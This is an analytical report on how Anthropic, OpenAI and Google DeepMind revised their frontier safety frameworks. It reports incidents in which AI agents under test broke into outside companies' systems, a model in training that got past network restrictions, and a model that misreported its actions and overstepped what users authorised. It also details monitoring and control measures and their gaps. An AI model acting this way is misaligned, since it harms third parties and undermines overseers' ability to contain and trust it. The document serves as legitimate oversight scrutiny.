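Other critics were more concerned with honesty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks to what extent Anthropic broke promises and had benefited from people relying on them. This is separate from whether the new policy is better, since someone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the old policy could accept every argument for the change and still have been misled.

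Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that its text had always allowed for less careful competitors. He accepts that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He asks critics to judge revisions on their merits instead of starting from a presumption against loosening. That is a fair way to judge a policy's contents, but a commitment is useful to outsiders only if they can expect the developer to keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

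Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked readers to remember that he had been right to call it empty. His reaction is reproduced in a forum copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and a reader there asked where he had said so in advance. Calling the policy empty also goes too far, since it did lead Anthropic to build and keep its ASL-3 protections.

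### From one company's risk to everyone's

Version 3.0 changes Anthropic's threat model as well as its commitments. The old policy addressed the harm that Anthropic's own models could do, while the new one addresses the harm that all developers' models could do together and treats Anthropic's decisions as one influence on that total.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose other companies' models create a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic's newest model would create a 2% chance if it were the only one in the world. The old policy addressed the 2%. But if most people who could misuse Anthropic's model could misuse a competitor's instead, releasing it might raise the total risk only to 5.2%. If holding it back let a careless rival take the lead, the total might rise to 6%. On these figures, releasing the model is safer, even though its risk on its own is still 2%.

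The conclusion depends heavily on the 6%, the hardest figure to estimate because it requires predicting how rivals would behave. Every company can also make the same calculation, and each might truthfully find that its own model adds little while the total remains far too high.

Anthropic has some protections against this. In its Risk Reports, it must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if it adds little to the total. If the company thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this argument plays a major role.

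Under the wider view, the attackers a developer should plan for also depend partly on how well other developers are governed. Under the industry recommendations for automated research, security should be strong enough to stop the most capable plausible thieves outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

Anthropic also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic doesn't explain the removal in the policy.

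### Competitors in the other frameworks

OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its framework ten months earlier, but as an exception to its rules. The table compares that marginal-risk clause with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
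| Effect on total risk | Anthropic must explain whether benefits justify the risks | Must not meaningfully increase |
| Minimum safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, such as ASL-3 protections against weapons | More protective than the competitor's |
| Disclosure | Comparison with competitors in a Risk Report, with possible redactions | Public acknowledgement and information to support the claim |
| Special approval | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | None named in the clause |

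OpenAI's clause is stricter about evidence because it requires that a competitor has already acted, whereas Anthropic rewrote its commitments in anticipation of competitors' behaviour. OpenAI also limits how much total risk can increase, which Anthropic doesn't. But OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than the competitor is weak if the competitor has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then satisfy it with very few of its own. Only OpenAI's judgement about total risk would prevent that.

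Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't explicitly apply the clause's conditions to this step, so the group could give some weight to a competitor's carelessness without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

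Google DeepMind's framework also allows for marginal risk, and the company's leadership seems to share Anthropic's view of the problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both companies had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators got involved.

Developers may be more tempted to use these clauses as safeguards become more expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a less careful competitor could avoid. When OpenAI rewrites its framework, it can tighten the marginal-risk clause or make it easier to use.

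## Have real incidents led developers to revise their threat models?

Incidents in 2026 quickly led OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models, but as of late November it doesn't appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in August the company promised to revise the framework. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have revised its policy since disclosing this.

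### The assumptions that failed

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's framework already treated a misaligned model as a possible threat actor, but the incident contradicted two assumptions, about what would contain such a model and when it would become dangerous.

One assumption was that isolation alone would contain a model under test. The 2025 framework had accepted this as a possible argument for safety. OpenAI has since tried to avoid depending on any single barrier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes new controls designed so that one compromised task or service would not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.

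The other assumption was that the main danger begins at deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models that reached Critical. At the time of the Hugging Face attack, no model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so none had triggered the requirement for cybersecurity safeguards. Astra, which played no part in the attack, later became the first model to reach that level.

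In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its released models at the time would have prevented the attack, based on tests it ran afterwards. It gave no details of those tests. If OpenAI is right, it already had adequate protections but wasn't using them on a model it was testing for hacking ability.

The framework also addressed danger before public release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, ailabwatch praised its prominent coverage of misaligned models during internal deployment, when employees use a model for their work, but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. OpenAI monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, but it did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

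According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious problem for any framework based on capability thresholds, because the precautions depend on an estimate of the model's ability and come too late if that estimate is too low.

OpenAI had found a milder version of the same problem when employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. It then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

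### What prompted the rewrite

In its August post, OpenAI attributed its new approach to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. It added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. The Free Press Journal reports that the company denied the measures were solely a response to the break-in and described them as part of a wider tightening of standards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* put more weight on the incident, reporting that it had made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

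OpenAI's account of the timing supports its claim that there was more than one cause. Immediately after the break-in, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems if they could run code or reach the internet through their tools. It added a requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools only after Astra's test results came in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on 6 August, the night before it published the post, that it could not rule out Critical capability. Still, the break-in may have made OpenAI react more strongly to those results, and the two causes came so close together that outsiders can't fully separate them.

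In August, OpenAI wrote only that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, though the press described the planned revision as a rewrite. OpenAI said it wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate. It had already promised in May, in its Frontier Governance Framework, to continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The August promise is more specific about the aims of the revision, but it includes no date and doesn't commit OpenAI to changing any particular threshold or threat model.

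### Practice changed before the document did

OpenAI's new monitoring first uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly each word or part of a word it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time for a capable hacking agent.

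The company now requires this monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) and all tests that involve tools. The rule still depends on estimating capability, but it covers models well below the Critical threshold, so a model whose capability is underestimated is less likely to go unmonitored.

In September, OpenAI came closest to publishing a revised threat model. *Path to Astra* describes two ways Astra could cause severe harm through cyberattacks: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI said the danger of unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as release. But it wrote this about models with Astra's level of hacking ability and justified its safeguards under the existing Critical threshold. It did not announce a general change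 to the framework.

OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, along with bait they could attack instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a substantial improvement, but the test covers a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

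On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before reinforcement learning on a frontier model. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, including research managers, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the training run. The safety case and any incidents would also count towards the performance reviews of those responsible for the run.

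OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the veto in the September proposal would let one safety executive stop a training run even if everyone else wanted to continue.

But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule limited to training might not have applied to it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. It's unclear whether that framework is the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

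In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi thought the proposals would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

OpenAI had already had another failure on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from research tasks within 35 seconds of an order. This makes the final step much faster, but staff or an automated system must still notice the problem and give the order.

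OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also rested on concerns outside the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within the limits they had authorised. The framework's Research Categories cover some related behaviour, but it has no threshold for dishonesty or overstepping instructions. Chief executive Sam Altman presented the decision as normal business, on the grounds that the model would not have served users well. The decision may therefore have been as much about product quality as about catastrophic risk.

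In November, OpenAI described a broader system with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment and system-level controls. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and access.

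Considering access is a useful addition, because a model with moderate ability and broad access may be more dangerous than a stronger one with no connection to the outside world. But OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its conclusions, so the group might not see all of them.

OpenAI was still using the old thresholds that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI rated this specialised hacking model Critical, up from High for the previous version. But OpenAI had already revised its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

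OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for the delay, since it was still learning which controls worked, and the September escape could have forced it to amend a framework it had only just published. But practices described in blog posts are easier to abandon. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through a formal process involving the Safety Advisory Group. If a practice was never added to the framework, OpenAI could drop it without a change log entry.

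### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided this work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

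OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The outlet added this reply to its article on 18 August and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

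In both accounts, separate leaders were responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still made up a preparedness team. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle this because it includes a reporting line but not how many people work on preparedness or whether they work together.

Constantin thought the important change was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, and specialists may well understand their own subject better than a general team would. But the three areas in OpenAI's reply are the framework's three Tracked Categories, and the Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in containment and monitoring that could affect any of them. In its reply, OpenAI didn't name a leader for those problems or for the Research Categories, which include undermining safeguards, and didn't say who is responsible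 for revising the framework.

The timing does not show that OpenAI reorganised the work because of the break-in weeks earlier, or that the change weakened its assessments, though it naturally raised suspicion. OpenAI later delayed Astra's release and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence that people responsible for safety still had influence.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within a few weeks that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's Claude models breached three companies.

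Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July, before it disclosed these incidents, so it was not a response to the disclosure. Version 3.4 still seems to have been current in mid-November. In the updates it posted through May 2026, Anthropic attributed changes to causes such as readers' questions and its own experience applying the policy. It did not mention in them any harm that one of its models did outside the company.

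The policy also has no obvious threshold for such an incident. Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The remaining threshold for misaligned AI concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily, which doesn't clearly describe a model attacking an outside company during a test. Anthropic may have improved its testing without changing the policy, as OpenAI did. But the incidents give it a good reason to explain why it dropped cyber operations and to say whether it still thinks that was right.

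Google DeepMind's latest framework, version 3.1, dates from April, so its change log predates the summer's incidents. But the company had already anticipated part of the problem in September 2025, when it extended its safety reviews to some internal uses of its models. Although those reviews would not necessarily have covered a model taking a hacking test, they show that a developer need not wait for a break-in to recognise that models can be dangerous before release.

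### Learning from incidents and from analysis

The table compares OpenAI's response in 2026 with earlier changes that followed analysis or routine experience.

| Change | Main cause | In the framework's text? | Effect on precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new research controls, 2026 | Break-in and Astra's test results | Apparently not yet | Stricter |
| OpenAI's version 2, 2025 | Testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field" | Yes | Mixed |
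| Anthropic's version 2.0, 2024 | First year of applying the policy | Yes | Mixed |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Mainly the prospect of careless competitors | Yes | Weaker promises, more reporting |
| Google DeepMind's reviews of internal use, 2025 | Possible undirected action by AI | Yes | Stricter |

Outsiders have firmer evidence for judging a revision when it follows a known incident than they have for most revisions. When OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework, it credited its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field, but readers could not tell which lesson had led to which change. After the Hugging Face incident, they could compare each new control with the failure and judge whether it addressed the problem.

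Incidents also push developers only toward more caution, because a break-in can show that a developer underestimated a danger, but no comparable event shows that it overestimated one. Developers need analysis to identify precautions that serve no purpose. Publishing their evidence is therefore especially important when they loosen a rule, since outsiders have no event to check it against.

A company that learns mainly from incidents may focus too narrowly on preventing a repeat of the last one. OpenAI avoided this to some extent by extending its monitoring to many kinds of training and testing, instead of only closing the route its agents had used, but another model got past OpenAI's network restrictions two months later.

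Learning from incidents is tolerable when the damage is limited, as with a break-in that the victim can investigate and recover from. But developers should not wait for a pandemic to learn that a model can help someone start one, so they have to revise their threat models for biological weapons using laboratory studies, expert judgement and near misses, even though that evidence will always be easier to dispute than a real attack.

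## Are thresholds revised just before a model would reach them?

Developers have often revised their frameworks shortly before releasing a model, but only some of those revisions could have changed how the developer had to treat the model. The clearest case is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic did not change the capability thresholds, but it narrowed the safeguards required once a model reached them, so it no longer had to stop certain members of its own staff from stealing the model.

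### Two kinds of insider

The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights. These included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. Anthropic excluded states that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

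In version 2.1, Anthropic had promised robust controls against "most insider risk", with an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 instead divided insiders into two groups:

- **Basic insiders** have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. Anthropic still had to guard against them.
- **Sophisticated insiders** have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic no longer had to guard against them.

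The term "sophisticated" describes an insider's access, regardless of skill. A researcher with regular access to the weights would be a sophisticated insider even with no talent for theft, while an expert hacker in the accounts department would be a basic one.

When Anthropic amended the footnote, it knew that the standard would soon apply. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections. The timing could still have an innocent explanation, since people read a rule more carefully once they have to implement it.

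Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, because the company had not determined that the model needed it. But the company also wrote that it could not rule out the need, and its policy required it to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold. ASL-3 was therefore less optional than the announcement suggests, and the wording of the security standard mattered.

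### Does the logged argument work?

In its change log, Anthropic gave three reasons for excluding insiders. The first was that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give many would-be weapon makers access to a model without safeguards. This seems plausible, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak, while using a stolen model requires powerful computers and someone willing to share it. But the same reasoning applies to theft by criminals and terrorists, and Anthropic still promised to protect the weights from them, so the argument can't justify excluding only insiders.

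Theft also looks more serious in Anthropic's own account of ASL-3 than in the log entry. The company explained that thieves could run the model on their own computers, out of reach of its monitoring, and would then have the "persistent and unfettered access" needed for the long series of exchanges at the centre of its threat model. By contrast, its testers found that universal jailbreaks took experts significant effort and that some made the model much less capable. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it could not do the same for a stolen copy. Theft therefore becomes relatively more important as defences against jailbreaks improve.

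Anthropic also argued that the number of employees who might be able to steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. This is the only reason that concerns insiders in particular, and it depends on a number the company didn't publish. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is below 1% with 75 such people and about 22% with 2,500.

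Anthropic did have controls that would hinder an insider. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. The company had also begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them slowly might give security staff time to notice. The actual loss of protection may therefore have been small.

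However, Anthropic had built one of its main controls for people its standard no longer covered under the new definition. In plans it called non-binding, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it would replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that several people must approve. It also planned to simulate insider attacks. Under version 2.2, an employee who can request temporary access is a sophisticated insider, a group the standard excludes.

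The third reason was that the danger from automated AI research, which is sabotage by the AI system itself, doesn't depend on theft. Yet the policy required ASL-3 security for a model that could do a junior researcher's job, which is hard to explain if theft was irrelevant. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a less careful developer could use a stolen model of this kind to speed up its own research. He also pointed out that ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

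This is the weakest of Anthropic's reasons, but it made little difference to Opus 4, because even the later Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Greenblatt objected mainly to the timing. The day after the activation, he wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He suspected that the security Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise it had little reason to change the wording. He acknowledged that temporary measures might have kept the company compliant. He didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself, but it bothered him that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it.

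The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic posted a dated notice, its reasons and a redline. But it called the change a minor revision, and although the edit was short, it is doubtful that its effect was minor.

Nothing Anthropic has published shows whether it would have failed the old standard. The promise to mitigate "most insider risk" was loose enough that the company might have argued it already complied. If it had fallen short, it could have used interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. It would have had to delete the weights only if those measures were inadequate.

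A later dispute showed how broad the exclusion might be. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could arrange for the weights to be stolen from their own data centres, although Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that ASL-3 protections covered cloud providers without exception, and later said that the May revision addressed the concern. Another employee, apparently Holden Karnofsky, also considered the scenario out of scope, because he counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders. On that reading, the exclusion also covered people who worked for other companies, although Anthropic had justified it by the small number of capable employees.

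Habryka estimated that this definition included 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. The employee disagreed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. He had assumed that "sophisticated" meant authorised access to the weights themselves, and even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to systems that process the weights.

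His substantive reply was better than the argument in the log. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought it was enough to keep out most opportunistic thieves. Habryka accepted this as reasonable but wanted it stated clearly in the policy. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. For known chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 of the policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, and it mentions malicious employees only at the threshold for automated research.

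Critics also faulted Anthropic for dropping its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, a change it made in version 2.1, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. After Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company told the outlet that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. A forum copy of the article includes this reply but notes that the original promise also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which the policy still lacked.

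### Would the old wording have changed the result?

A revision just before a release matters most if the old rule would have required something different. The table pairs eight revisions with a major release that followed. The exception is Anthropic's version 3.0, for which the most informative model is one the company had assessed two weeks before the revision.

| Revision | Model | Gap | Different result under the old wording? |
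|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 days | Unclear |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 days | Yes, on defining the ASL-4 tests |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 day | Probably not |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days | Possibly, on security |
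| Google DeepMind 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 8 weeks | Unclear for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, assessed by 10 February 2026 | 14 days earlier | No, but possibly for later models |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | 14 days | Possibly |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 16 days | Possibly |

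OpenAI's revision has the shortest gap but is one of the less suspicious. It removed an awkward test, the persuasion rating that the old framework would have required for o3, but o3 would probably have passed. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that o3 was much more persuasive than earlier models, which had stayed below the level that blocked a release.

Anthropic removed the junior researcher threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, two weeks after admitting how hard it was to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from misaligned models, which overlapped with the sabotage reports it was already writing. The revision therefore did more to spare Anthropic an awkward finding than to spare it burdensome precautions.

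The strongest evidence that a revision may have affected whether a model crossed a threshold comes from version 3.3, which required a model to substitute for a scarce specialist rather than significantly help an expert team. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The quoted phrase is close to the old capability test, so Mythos 5 might have met that part of the old threshold. But the old threshold also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, and the phrase doesn't establish that. Meeting the old threshold would have committed Anthropic only to fairly modest extra precautions.

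In July, Anthropic revised its test for automated research to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. The company could have met the old test sooner, but it declared the new one met in November, so the revision delayed that finding by at most about four months. However, the test mainly concerns the company's overall rate of progress, and Anthropic did not have to apply it before releasing Opus 5.

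### How often would this happen by chance?

If a company releases a major model every *G* days and revises its policy on a random day, the chance that the revision falls in the last *w* days before a release is *w*/*G*. The next table uses two actual gaps between Anthropic releases, the 87 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and the 45 days between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

| Revision comes within | Releases 87 days apart | Releases 45 days apart |
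|---|---|---|
| 8 days of the next release | 9% | 18% |
| 16 days | 18% | 36% |
| 30 days | 34% | 67% |

Counting smaller releases would raise all of these figures. Anthropic also revises its policy often, with four updates between April and July 2026. If each update had an independent 36% chance of falling within 16 days of the next release, at least two would do so about 45% of the time. It is therefore unremarkable that versions 3.3 and 3.4 both did.

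The eight-day gap in May 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, but innocent revisions also tend to come shortly before launches, because companies want new rules in place by then and discover problems while preparing. Even if every self-serving revision came in the final eight days, the gap would only double the odds of a self-serving motive if half of innocent revisions came then too. If only 9% of innocent revisions did, the gap would multiply those odds by about 11.

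Revisions that add precautions also come before releases. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold about eight weeks before it released Gemini 3 Pro, then tested the model against it. Counting only the revisions that loosened a rule will therefore show a pattern of loosening before releases, whether or not developers time those revisions deliberately.

### What the dates can show

To judge whether a test result prompted a revision, outsiders would need to know when the company drafted the new wording and what it knew about the model at the time. Anthropic has published neither for the insider exclusion. The date a version takes effect doesn't reveal when the company decided on the changes. Karnofsky, for example, had pushed for version 3.0 for a year before it appeared.

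Developers have also sometimes left a threshold in place when they could have moved it to avoid an inconvenient finding. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but in September it still rated Astra Critical under the existing wording and accepted the stronger safeguards. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November while it was preparing to sell shares, which gave it an obvious reason to avoid bad news.

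Timing is most useful for deciding which revisions deserve a closer look. The insider exclusion deserves one because Anthropic knew which model the standard would apply to, loosened a requirement, and gave reasons that only partly supported the change. A developer could address much of the suspicion about a revision's timing by assessing its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. For a change to a capability threshold, most of the testing would be the same under either wording, so this should take little extra work.

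## Do the change notes cite evidence, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe twenty changes to threat models and thresholds in their current logs. None comes with a study, dataset or test result that an outsider could use to check it. The companies give a reason for eleven of them, and that reason is nearly always an argument. The logs also omit some changes. For example, OpenAI did not log that it had dropped a general promise to test specially fine-tuned models, and Anthropic did not log that it had made it easier to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless.

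### Twenty logged changes

The table covers four questions about each change. Can a reader tell what changed? Does the company give a reason? Does that reason rest on argument, experience or evidence? Does the company cite anything an outsider could check?

| | Anthropic, RSP | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, FSF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged changes | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
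| Clear what changed | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Reason given: argument | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Reason given: experience | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reason given: cited evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim stated, but no reason | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Neither aim nor reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Source an outsider can check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classification is this report's own, and a few entries could reasonably go elsewhere. It includes changes to the harms a framework covers, the attackers or attacks it assumes, and its capability thresholds, but not changes to testing or governance.

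Four of Anthropic's ten changes come from version 2.0, two from version 2.1, and one each from versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4. OpenAI's seven changes are its new definitions of High and Critical, the removal of the Low and Medium levels, and five changes to its categories. Google DeepMind's three changes are the lower weapons threshold, the merged misalignment domain, and the higher security level against insiders and non-state thieves.

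Stating the aim of a change is weaker than giving a reason for it, because an aim doesn't explain what was wrong with the old rule. Anthropic, for example, said it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but didn't explain how the earlier threshold fell short.

The count includes reasons from anywhere in the framework document, which helps OpenAI because it put most of its reasons in a box outside the log. In the box's passage on persuasion, OpenAI links to some of its own studies and reports, but it uses them to describe its continuing work, and they don't show that persuasion fails the criteria for inclusion. The only experience OpenAI cites is that the Low and Medium levels played no operational part in its preparedness work.

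Three major revisions add nothing to the count because their log entries don't describe the changes. Google DeepMind gives only dates for versions 2.0 and 3.0, and Anthropic's entry for version 3.0 only links to its announcement, which is longer and better supported than any log entry and quotes an outside report from RAND.

Google DeepMind's notes leave the most unexplained. The GovAI review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* could only guess why the company had merged two risk domains, saying it was "presumably because" they involve similar threats and need similar precautions. The reviewer also thought the company could better justify the thresholds it chose.

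Some changes don't need cited evidence. Anthropic's decision in version 3.4 not to count constant progress as acceleration is mainly about what its threshold should mean, which no experiment could settle. But many of the arguments depend on facts. Anthropic excluded insiders partly because few employees could steal a model, and OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a Research Category partly because of the physical barriers to building them. Both companies could have cited a figure or a source for these claims.

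### Anthropic's longer testing interval

Anthropic's 2024 change to its testing schedule isn't included in the count, but it is a good example of a change justified by experience. The first version of its policy required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training. It also required evaluations every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training on more specific material) and better tools. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold rule but extended the three-month interval to six months.

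Anthropic's logged reason was that frequent testing had made its testing less thorough. This is plausible, but the company gave no figures for how long a round took or what its teams had to skip. It said on its web page that finishing one round three days late had led to better evaluations. That supports giving teams more time, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months.

Anthropic could have cited better evidence. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman's comparison of versions 1.0 and 2.0, quotes an earlier Anthropic report on its Claude 3 evaluations. In that report, Anthropic wrote that it had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities, meaning its tests had not drawn out everything the model could do.

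Citing that report would have strengthened the case for slower, more careful testing. It would also have been awkward, because Anthropic claimed on its web page that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. When Stein-Perlman objected, an Anthropic employee involved in the revision replied that there had been significant under-elicitation. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests would probably not have shown that any model had crossed one.

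The log also omits how the new interval works. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown fourfold, and begin a full assessment if either had happened. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if the company checked after five and a half months and again two months later, it could go seven and a half months without starting a full assessment. He agreed that Anthropic surely intended a six-month limit, but wanted a commitment that outsiders could state clearly.

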